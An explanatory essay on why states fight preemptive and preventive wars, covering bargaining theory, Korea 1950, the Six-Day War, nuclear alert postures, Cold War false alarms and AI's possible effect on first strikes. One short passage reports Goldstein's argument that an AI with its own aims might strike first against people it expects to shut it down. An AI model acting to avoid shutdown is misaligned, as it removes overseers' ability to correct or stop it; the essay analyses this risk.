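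In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening preventive action. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence on its own, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. No state would make the attempt because each would expect this response.

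Bargaining theory gives the idea some support. In work discussed by Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from deliberate investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, which a state can choose not to make. In the steep example, suppose the rising side can choose not to grow, so that the balance stays at 0.9 to 0.1. It then gets 0.1 in each of the two periods, or 0.2 in total. If it tries to grow and its rival attacks, it can expect only 0.1. A visible attempt to grow is therefore a mistake, and the threat of war deters it without a war.

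Secrecy changes the rising side's calculation, because if it grows unnoticed it gets 0.1 in the first period and at least 0.7 in the second. It will try to grow in secret unless it thinks the chance of being caught is more than six in seven. The rival knows this, so it cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof of restraint, and may attack a state that has held back. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

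Several critics of the sabotage proposal focus on this gap between the theory and what states can observe. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, partly because states cannot easily see how far a rival has got. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is more sympathetic, set out changes the scheme would need to meet the ordinary conditions for deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state responds to an attack that has already begun, whereas the sabotage scheme requires it to decide which step in a research programme goes too far and to act before that step has done any harm.

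A state risks less by sabotaging a rival's computer cluster than by starting a nuclear war, so a threat of sabotage is easier to believe. But the lower risk also means that a smaller decline in relative power is enough to justify sabotage, so a state may use it against rivals it would never have invaded. The state may also misjudge the risk, because, as Levy points out in a later article, a limited preventive strike can escalate to full-scale war if the target responds with force.

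The threat of sabotage can create further windows of opportunity. A leader that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres, protect them or disable the rival's means of attack. The rival then has to act before those protections are finished, even if superintelligence is still years away. Each side could come to fear that the other will attack within days over an advantage that neither yet has. The proposal includes clear rules for escalation and more transparency to prevent this, but its success depends largely on whether states would accept the transparency before they trusted one another.

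### Bargaining between people and AI systems

Some philosophers and lawyers have applied the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems that have their own aims. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), argues that both of Fearon's causes of war would be unusually strong here. People find it hard to measure an AI system's abilities or interpret its reasoning, and those abilities might grow in sudden jumps, so neither side could rely on a bargain made beforehand. People might want to shut the system down while they still could, and the system might act first because it expected this. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, this could happen even if both would prefer to cooperate. Goldstein's remedies include measuring capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow, so that power shifts more gradually. Peter Salib and Goldstein,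 in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking. Like any promise to a rising power, this arrangement would be most secure while neither side expected to stop needing the other.

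## Korea 1950 and the Six-Day War: how often fear of attack has caused war

Strategists had warned since the 1950s that fear of a first strike could start a war. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter checked how often it had. His article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, concluded that preemptive wars almost never happen. Of the 67 wars since 1815 that he examined, he counted three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

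According to Van Evera, Reiter distinguished preemptive wars from preventive ones by whether the attacker feared an immediate attack or a more remote one. He left out attacks on neutral countries by states already at war, such as Germany's invasions of Norway and the Low Countries in 1940, although Hitler ordered them partly because he expected Britain and France to move in first. Reiter counted the First World War as preemptive because he regarded Germany's mobilization, though not Russia's, as preemptive.

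Other researchers have used different criteria and drawn up different lists. Van Evera also requires that the attacker see an advantage in moving first. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted preemptive and preventive wars together.

| War | Reiter: preemptive? | Van Evera: preemptive? | Lindley: preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870 | No | Probably | Yes |
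| First World War, 1914 | Yes | Yes, but because of Russia's mobilization and Germany's attack on Belgium | No |
| Germany's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries, 1940 | Excluded | Yes | Not listed separately |
| China's entry into Korea, 1950 | Yes | No | Unclear, and listed only as North Korea's war |
| Israel's attack on Egypt, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the 1967 war is on all three lists.

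### China's attack in November 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American troops under a United Nations command came to the South's defence. In September their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, landed troops behind the North Korean army, which soon collapsed. From 7 October he pushed into North Korea towards the Yalu River, the border with China. On 26 November a Chinese force of about 300,000 that had secretly crossed into Korea attacked his army and inflicted what Van Evera calls the worst ground defeat in American military history.

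In *Striking First*, Richard Betts (2003) writes that the Chinese feared the Americans would move against them after reaching the Yalu. He thinks the Americans almost certainly would not have done so. Van Evera likewise finds no sign that American leaders were considering a first strike on China in October 1950.

Mao Zedong also probably did not expect an attack within days. When he decided to intervene, in the first half of October, he meant to hold a line across the middle of North Korea, build up his forces and attack perhaps six months later. He changed this plan soon after 15 October because MacArthur was advancing so fast that he overran the positions Mao had meant to defend, and because MacArthur had split his army into two columns, strung out along narrow roads on either side of a mountain range.

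Surprise was very valuable to China. The 440,000 United Nations troops slightly outnumbered the Chinese and 83,000 North Koreans combined, and had much greater firepower. But MacArthur thought he faced between 40,000 and 71,000 Chinese, and had not prepared for a major attack.

The Chinese worked hard to keep him from seeing his mistake. They had issued six warnings between 25 September and 13 October, one of them explicit, but said almost nothing after that. Their advance units fought the Americans for two weeks and then disappeared. They told their own soldiers that the force was smaller than it was and ordered some to surrender, so that American interrogators would hear the low figures from men who believed them. Five days before the attack, they released 27 wounded prisoners to suggest that they were short of supplies and retreating. American officials decided that the earlier warnings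 had been a bluff.

Mao had motives besides fear. Research that Van Evera cites suggests that Mao decided to fight because the Americans had entered North Korea at all, and that he hoped to drive them out of the whole peninsula. He also expected a short, limited war, but China lost some 900,000 dead. Van Evera therefore seems right to list the attack as opportunistic. China had reason to dislike an American army on its border, but it struck when it did because MacArthur had given it an unusually good target.

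The advantage of surprise may still have helped cause the war by making it dangerous for China to say what it wanted. If Mao had convincingly threatened to attack unless the Americans withdrew, MacArthur could have pulled his army together or struck first. Van Evera thinks President Truman might have found a way to leave North Korea had he known the consequences of staying. China could not convince him of those consequences without losing its ability to inflict them.

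### Israel's attack in June 1967

On 14 May 1967 Egypt began sending troops into the Sinai desert, towards Israel, and later closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli leaders came to expect an attack. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told the prime minister that the Egyptians were anxious to strike first and that letting them would be fatal. On 5 June the Israeli air force destroyed 66% of Egypt's aircraft and lost 10% of its own smaller fleet.

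The gain from going first was therefore very large, and Israel understood this better than Egypt did. Dayan had predicted that Egypt would lose at least 100 aircraft, while Egyptian air force officers thought an Israeli first strike could destroy at most a fifth of theirs. To encourage the Egyptians to relax, Israel sent soldiers on leave, and two days before the attack Dayan told the press that diplomacy must have a chance.

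Israel had reasons to attack even if no Egyptian strike was imminent. Betts points out that Israel could match the Arab armies only by calling up its reserves, and could not keep so many workers in uniform for long without risking economic collapse. Egypt could therefore put Israel under growing pressure just by leaving its troops in the Sinai. Israel also wanted to reopen the strait, and many Arabs believed that it wanted territory.

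The evidence that Egypt was about to attack was circumstantial, though Betts thinks such evidence is never much better. He considers Israel's 1967 attack the only actual preemptive war that was clearly right to fight. Egypt's conduct fits either a planned attack or a gamble that went wrong. Its forces did not strike during the three weeks of the crisis. President Nasser believed he could safely risk war because he expected the United States to make Israel return any land it took, as it had after the Suez war of 1956. He might therefore have threatened Israel without intending to fire first.

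Van Evera concludes that Egypt and Israel would probably have fought even if striking first had brought no advantage. If so, fear of a first strike may not have been needed to cause the Six-Day War, the only war that all three lists include.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling's idea was narrower than preemption. His householder shoots because he thinks the burglar is afraid of him, whereas a state that preempts usually expects an attack for some other reason, such as an enemy's wish for territory. Van Evera searched history for cases of Schelling's kind and found only one, which he thought was weak.

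In the Israeli debates of 1967, General Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, warned on 25 May that Egypt might attack that night if Soviet intelligence had told it of Israel's plan to strike its air force. On 4 June Dayan told the cabinet that if the Egyptians thought Israel intended to attack, they would try to attack a day earlier. Neither man developed the point, and Van Evera suspects they made it for effect. Schelling's theory was well known by then, so they may have borrowed the argument from him.

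Van Evera explains the rarity of such reasoning by citing Jervis's finding that governments tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others. A government that does not realize its neighbour is frightened has no reason to expect that neighbour to attack out of fear. This mistake usually makes conflicts worse, but here it removes a motive for striking. A government that realized how threatening it looked to its enemy might therefore become more afraid of that enemy.

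### When no peaceful bargain can hold

Fearon offers a different explanation for the rarity of preemptive war, based on the size of the first-strike advantage. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

Suppose two states are dividing a territory worth 1. Whichever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the other has a 40% chance. If each side loses 0.15 by fighting, striking first is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. Neither side will attack as long as it has at least 0.45 of the territory, so any division that gives one side between 0.45 and 0.55 can last.

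If war costs each side only 0.05, striking first is worth 0.55. Both sides would then need 0.55 of the territory, which is impossible. In general, no peaceful division can hold if

*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>f</sub> is a side's chance of winning if it strikes first, *p*<sub>s</sub> is its chance if it is struck first, and the *c* terms are the two sides' costs of war. The first-strike advantage here is 0.2. This is less than the combined costs of 0.3 in the first case but more than the 0.1 in the second.

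Even in the second case, both sides would prefer an equal split to war. If each were equally likely to strike first, war would be worth 0.45 to each side and the split would be worth 0.5. But each could get 0.55 by breaking the agreement, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Fearon doubts that reciprocal fear of surprise attack has caused many wars, if any. Rivals in such a position could never have been at peace, yet the European powers of July 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* also says that first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war.

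Fearon's condition is stricter than the one for a war of mutual fear. In the first case, with costs of 0.15 and an equal split, a side that trusts its opponent will keep the peace, because peace gives it 0.5 and attacking gives it 0.45. But if each side wins half the time when both attack at once, it will do better to attack if it thinks the chance that the other is about to attack is more than one in three. Fearon sets this possibility aside because he thinks two governments that both wanted peace could easily agree to keep it. That seems too optimistic if the danger comes from a faulty warning system, because talking does not repair the system, as Baliga and Sjöström pointed out.

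A smaller first-strike advantage can also contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive. With costs of 0.15 and no advantage to either side, any share between 0.35 and 0.65 would keep the peace. The advantage in the example cuts that range to a third. The two sides are then more likely to fail to agree on a share within it if they are bluffing about their strength or disputing something hard to divide. Reiter's count leaves out this effect.

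### Political reasons to wait

A state that strikes first often suffers politically. Neutral countries may side with the victim, and the victim's people become more willing to fight. Van Evera thinks this harm usually outweighs the military gain. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, for example, succeeded tactically but united Americans against Japan. Reiter also thought that political consequences held governments back from striking first.

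Such political costs can make a bargain possible when military considerations alone would rule it out. In the example with war costs of 0.05, suppose the side that attacks first also loses 0.08 in foreign and domestic support. Striking first is then worth 0.47 instead of 0.55, and any share between 0.47 and 0.53 can last. In 1967, Israel took the political cost seriously enough to wait an extra week to seek American approval, even though it feared Egypt would attack in the meantime.

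Betts puts more weight on uncertainty. Governments can rarely tell whether an opponent is preparing to attack or taking precautions because it is frightened too. A government that starts a war is certain to suffer losses, while the attack it wants to forestall may never come. It therefore has a reason to wait even when it sees a large advantage in going first, though that reason weakens as the evidence of a coming attack gets stronger.

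### A higher count

Lindley's figure is several times higher than Reiter's. He examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, using databases that record who attacked and which states wanted to change the status quo. When a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that was not, he assumed it acted to forestall a threat. Fifteen wars, or 19%, met this test. In eleven others, either both sides wanted change or neither did, and counting them all would raise the share to 33%.

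Lindley compared the attackers' strength to estimate how many of the eleven unclear wars were preemptive or preventive. In the fifteen clear cases, the attacker had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power. States that attacked to change the status quo had 70%, presumably because they could choose when to attack. Adding the eleven unclear wars to the fifteen raised the average only to 48%, about what one would expect if eight of the eleven were also preemptive or preventive. His best estimate was therefore 23 wars, or 29%.

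This does not contradict Reiter's 4.5%. The databases do not record how soon an attacker expected trouble, so Lindley could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, and preventive wars may account for most of the difference. His rule also produces some strange results. It counts the Vietnam War, because the United States, a status quo power, attacked North Vietnam, but not the First World War. Lindley left these classifications unchanged so nobody could accuse him of choosing his data, and he hoped errors in the two directions would cancel out.

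### Van Evera's tests

Van Evera agrees with Reiter that reciprocal fear is rare, but objects to dismissing first-move advantages altogether. He thinks three major wars in 180 years are enough to take a cause seriously. Reiter had noted that the wish to preempt never caused a war by itself, even in his three cases. Van Evera replies that hardly any cause of war would pass that test.

His own tests check whether leaders who see a first-move advantage hide their strength and grievances, cut diplomacy short, and explain that they are doing so to gain surprise or deny it to the enemy, as they should if such advantages matter. China in 1950 fits these predictions best. It stopped warning the Americans and began to lull them at about the time the American army became vulnerable, and he knows of no competing theory that predicts this change. The Americans, who saw no advantage in striking first,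 did not change their behaviour in the same way.

Van Evera thinks the perceived advantage of moving first was very likely necessary for war in 1914 and quite possibly in 1950, but probably not in 1967. He adds four more wars for which it may have been necessary: Prussia's attack on Austria in 1740, Germany's on Norway in 1940, and the Middle East wars of 1956 and 1973. Secrecy often helped cause these wars. In 1956, for instance, Britain, France and Israel hid their plan to attack Egypt from the United States, so they did not discover how strongly it would oppose them.

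Van Evera acknowledges that these judgements about what would otherwise have happened are speculative. He also picked his three main cases partly because leaders in them saw large advantages, so the cases are good evidence of how such leaders act but not of how often the situation arises. His answer to that question is close to Reiter's. He finds a substantial real advantage in perhaps four of the wars he discusses (1904, 1950, 1967 and 1973) and thinks leaders have imagined one much more often.

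### Offence and war since 1648

If first-strike advantages cause wars, one might expect more wars in periods when attacking is easier. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, tested this and got mixed results. Two findings support the expectation. Distance protects a defender, and 88% of the wars between states since 1815 were between neighbours or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea. Nuclear weapons make conquest extremely dangerous, and by 1997 the major powers had not fought one another for decades.

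Changes in conventional warfare, however, suggest the opposite. Fearon judged the offence-defence balance by how wars turned out, taking long wars of attrition as a sign of strong defence and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offence.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fighting | Long sieges, few decisive battles | Short campaigns, decisive battles |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
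| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Great powers thus fought each other less than a third as often in the period when attack was more effective. Fearon's explanation is that easier attack makes war riskier. A king who lost a war in the eighteenth century might give up a border town, while a ruler who lost one after Napoleon might find an enemy army in his capital. No monarch of a major power lost the throne after a war between 1648 and the French Revolution, but 44% of governments that started and lost a war between 1815 and 1975 were violently replaced.

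In Fearon's example, a state cares more about keeping its last piece of territory than about gaining one more. If war is equally likely to end in total victory or total defeat, the state would accept as little as a quarter of the territory to avoid fighting. If a stalemate that leaves it with half is as likely as each of those outcomes, it would accept no less than about a third. There is therefore more room for a peaceful settlement when war can't end in stalemate.

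This comparison is only indirect evidence about preemption. Attacking can be effective even when attacking first brings little advantage, and four wars are a small sample. Fearon also accepts that other changes after 1815 helped keep the peace, including a better diplomatic settlement and rulers' greater need to justify wars to their people. But his argument helps explain why Europe avoided a general war for so long before 1914, when faith in the offensive was at its height. The belief that losing a war could mean losing everything may have made leaders cautious for years, then made them hurry once a crisis convinced them that war was near.

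### What rarity proves

Reiter's figure is a share of wars, so it does not measure how often dangerous crises lead to war. Suppose that since 1815 there had been only six crises in which a government expected an attack and had much to gain by striking first. Three preemptive wars would then mean that half of these crises led to war. If there had been 300 such crises, the risk would have been one in a hundred. To estimate the actual risk, a researcher would need a list of crises that includes those that ended peacefully.

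Leaders may also avoid the most dangerous crises because they recognise the risk. Fearon suggests that this happened after 1815, when governments that had seen what Napoleon's mass armies could do may have kept their own armies small and co-operated against anyone who tried to build a larger one. If so, fear of a military technology that favoured attack would have produced peace.

Van Evera accepts that a first-move advantage could make states so careful that they avoid wars, but says that examples are hard to find. The objection has some force, although a crisis that leaders prevented would leave few records. In the 1950s, American strategists who worried about surprise attack urged their government to protect its bombers. If their advice prevented a war, a count of wars would make their fears look unfounded.

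## Nuclear forces on alert, from bombers to AI-assisted warning

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, was one of the strategists who urged the United States to protect its bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country with hydrogen bombs could deter an attack only if it could still strike back after suffering one, which strategists now call a second-strike capability. He was disputing the many Western writers of the 1950s who compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the cost of its own life.

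The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs, attacking would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never arrive. Even if they were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters so strong that a single missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, the Soviet Union could aim a thousand missiles at each shelter, and each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

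Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and surviving the attack was only one of them. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If a bomber had an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, about a third of the force would complete its mission. If its chance of surviving the attack fell to 10%, only 4% would. The attacker could also study all six hurdles in advance and strike when the defender was weakest.

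The public overestimated how well American bombers could avoid such an attack. Many people believed that a third of them were in the air and ready to fight at any time. Wohlstetter pointed to congressional hearings showing that the bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs.

### Why exposed weapons tempt both sides

In chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that if a country has to assume its enemy will strike first, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10% chance of surviving. Either force leaves 200 bombers for retaliation.

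But in a crisis, the two forces create different incentives. The owner of the exposed force has 2,000 bombers if it strikes first and 200 if it waits. The owner of the protected force has 200 either way, so it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. An enemy that attacks first can destroy 1,800 of the exposed bombers but none of the protected ones. The enemy also knows that the owner of the exposed bombers is under pressure to use them early, which gives it another reason to attack. Schelling therefore thought a country could benefit if its enemy's weapons were safe, because an enemy that did not fear for its forces would have less reason to strike in a panic.

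More weapons can also make a first strike harder. In Schelling's example, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's missiles, and the defender needs about 100 survivors to retaliate effectively.

| Defender's missiles | Missiles needed to leave only 100 | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

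With 200 missiles each, either side could disarm the other. With 800 each, an attacker would need three times as many as its opponent, and would have trouble building the extra 1,600 in secret. Schelling concluded that disarmament does not automatically make surprise attack less likely. But his calculation assumed one warhead per missile, and in the 1970s both superpowers began to deploy missiles that carried several. If each missile carries three warheads, 800 missiles can hit as many targets as 2,400 single-warhead missiles, and two equal forces in silos become tempting targets again.

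### Protecting weapons and protecting cities

Schelling thought an air defence with a 50% chance of saving Chicago from a hydrogen bomb would be little comfort. But a defence that reliably saved a large share of the bomber force might prevent the attack, because the Soviet Union would know that retaliation would follow.

Defending cities can increase the fear of attack. Suppose one side builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. The shield makes little difference against an attack with 1,000 warheads. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of them on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. The shield is therefore most useful if its owner strikes first, so a rival has reason to worry about it even if the owner built it for protection.

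Schelling compared the balance of terror to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each side holding the other's population at risk to guarantee its good behaviour. On this reasoning, a missile that can destroy a city but not another missile is a defensive weapon, and the submarine that carries it is reassuring as long as nobody can find it. He thought the US Navy had to search for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed. The same reasoning led him to conclude that more destructive retaliatory weapons might be welcome.

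One objection at the time was that if both sides' forces were perfectly safe, the Soviet Union might doubt that the United States would keep its promise to defend its allies when doing so meant starting a suicidal war. Schelling accepted that a threat of all-out retaliation would become less believable. But he thought a threat of limited retaliation might become more believable, because a country whose forces were safe would be less likely to mistake a small attack for the start of a large one. Safer forces could therefore make countries somewhat more willing to risk smaller wars.

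### Open Skies and the Geneva conference

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their military sites from the air. Under this "Open Skies" plan, neither side could have prepared a large attack unseen. The Soviet leadership rejected it as espionage.

Schelling valued the idea because inspection can help the country under inspection. If it isn't planning an attack, it wants its rival to know. He distinguished a system that catches the guilty by searching for hidden evidence from one that lets the innocent prove their innocence. The second might be easier to build for a crisis, when each side would badly want its rival to believe the truth.

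The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described such a crisis in 1958. Meteors or electronic interference might appear on Soviet radar screens, as they had on American ones, and bombers from both countries might take off in response. When the two fleets noticed each other over the Arctic, each country would conclude that the other was really attacking. Schelling pointed out that a verbal assurance would not be enough to turn them back. The two sides would have to plan a sequence of withdrawals that gave neither an advantage, and be able to watch each other carry it out. They would have a few hours at most to arrange this, so he recommended preparing the communications and inspectors beforehand.

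Experts from five Western and five communist countries met in Geneva in November and December 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of how to observe bombers, missiles and submarines. The Soviet side wanted to combine inspection with political measures, such as reducing foreign forces in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The conference adjourned after almost six weeks without agreement.

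Schelling's chapter suggests that they would have faced serious problems even with more goodwill. Aerial photographs might reveal an army massing over several weeks, but inspectors watching for a missile attack would have to send a trustworthy warning within hours, and eventually within minutes. Thorough inspection could also show an attacker where to aim. Schelling recalled that a hurricane had once put a very large share of America's main bombers out of action. If the Soviet Union had known, it would have been sure of a few days of safety.

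A warning is also useful only if the defender can act on it. A government can send more bombers into the air, but crews tire and fuel runs out, so the enemy might wait for them to land. The government would then have a few days to negotiate a reassuring agreement, or it would face pressure to attack before its readiness declined.

Arms control was still useful despite these difficulties. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) that enemies could cooperate, even without disarming, to make each other's retaliatory forces more secure and less prone to accidents. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

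### Launch on warning

A country that can't protect its missiles may instead plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, launch on warning, can deter a first strike because the attacker may hit only empty silos. But it makes retaliation depend on sensors, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back. Bombers can turn back, and Wohlstetter supported a "fail-safe" procedure under which they would take off on an uncertain warning and return unless they received a definite order to continue.

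Missiles leave little time to check whether a warning is real. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in roughly half that time. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but officers must then compare reports from different sensors and contact the president, whose order must reach the missile crews in time for them to act. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have between three and seven minutes to decide.

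The United States has kept launch on warning as an option without promising to use it. Its submarines at sea would survive an attack on the missile silos, so they do not need to launch quickly. A president who trusts the submarines can therefore wait for proof of an attack, but would have to accept losing most of the land-based missiles if the warning were real.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

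On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at bomber headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack, meant for a test, had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did President Carter's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain about the danger of such mistakes. NORAD later moved its tests to a separate site.

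The alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. To check its communication lines, NORAD continually sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber headquarters saw two incoming missiles, then many more, then none, while the Pentagon's screens showed different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off from Hawaii. The officers on duty grew suspicious because the numbers were inconsistent and the sensors had reported no attack. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

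Robert Gates, later the American defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that a military assistant telephoned Brzezinski in the middle of the night to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to ring the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Historians are unsure whether this happened in 1979 or 1980. If Gates's account is accurate, one of these alarms came within about a minute of reaching the president.

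The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, probably because of sunlight reflecting from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not yet check the reports by radar, because newly launched missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, so he reported a malfunction.

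Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that a report of an attack from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. This is possible, but other officers stood between him and the leaders, and the leaders could have waited several minutes to see whether radar confirmed the attack. Nobody can know what they would have done, but Petrov did stop the report early, using a judgement about American strategy that was not part of the warning system.

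In both American cases, a second source of information contradicted the alarm before anyone with authority to launch had to decide. These checks might have worked less well in a severe crisis. Officers who already expected an attack might have explained away a radar that showed nothing, and a government that feared for its weapons would have had less patience with contradictory reports. This is the danger in Schelling's warning model, where a side acts on weaker evidence as it grows more afraid.

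### What Soviet leaders feared during Able Archer 83

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The United States was due to deploy new missiles in West Germany shortly afterwards, and Soviet leaders feared these could reach them within minutes. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a Western first strike since 1981, and it also used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American attack. According to a 1990 review by President Bush's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, the program's operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears.

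The board found that Soviet forces had raised their nuclear readiness in response to the exercise, and it took seriously the possibility that fear in Moscow was real. American intelligence had judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on Eastern European archives, also rejects the idea that the exercise nearly led to war. It argues that Soviet-bloc intelligence services followed the exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise.

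Raised readiness alone does not prove that a commander expects an attack. He may put aircraft on alert because an enemy exercise would be good cover for one and precautions take little effort. The evidence supports the view that some Soviet officers took such precautions. There is much weaker evidence that political leaders believed an attack was coming, and no good evidence that they were about to strike first.

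The American response may have mattered more than the original fear. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising Western readiness to match it. If NATO had also gone on alert, Soviet officers would have seen new evidence of an attack during an exercise that already resembled one. Days later, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to reassure them. Until then, Washington had underestimated how threatening it looked, as Jervis found that governments do.

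### Could AI make a first strike safe?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagines an extreme case of vulnerable forces: a "safe first strike", in which the attacker could destroy its enemy's weapons and escape retaliation. Two countries able to strike this way might each attack out of fear, even if neither wanted anything the other had. The Cold War was less dangerous than this because submarines turned out, partly by luck, to be hard to find.

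Some writers think AI could remove this protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and of AI systems that locate every mobile missile launcher. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that reliable tracking of submarines could make a country less confident in its ability to retaliate.

AI would probably find submarines by combining many weak signals. Microphones pick up faint sounds, magnetic sensors detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar may show traces of a wake. Software could compare these signals and direct underwater drones towards likely targets.

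Mobile launchers are an easier problem, because satellites already produce more pictures than analysts can study. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of its last sighting after an hour, and within 25 kilometres after half an hour. If AI halves the delay between the last sighting and the strike, the area to search or bombard falls by three quarters.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke to 80,000 Hours with Lalwani, thinks countermeasures would usually defeat such efforts. Many are cheap. A country can cover roads with netting, build decoy launchers, jam sensors or play recorded submarine noise underwater. It can also drive its launchers faster. In the example above, doubling their speed would cancel the benefit of halving the delay. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where an enemy would have trouble placing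 sensors.

A safe first strike also has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, it is still only about 90%. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to destroy the launchers, silos and bombers, with no chance to rehearse against the real forces. Even then, a British submarine might retaliate on instructions the prime minister wrote in advance.

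Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles, but it faces similar problems. Attackers can add cheap decoys and fire many missiles together. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

Experts disagree about whether a first strike has to destroy all of the enemy's weapons to be tempting. In the traditional theory of deterrence, destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long put some value on limiting damage, since losing two cities is better than losing twenty. If leaders think this way, improvements that fall well short of making a first strike safe could still affect their decisions in a crisis they expect to end in war.

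The case for countermeasures is strongest if a country has years to adopt them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then build sensors and defences faster than weaker states could respond. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might temporarily outpace a rival's defences. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all. He adds that a rival would notice a network of millions of underwater sensors but might not notice a sudden improvement in how a country analyses data it already collects.

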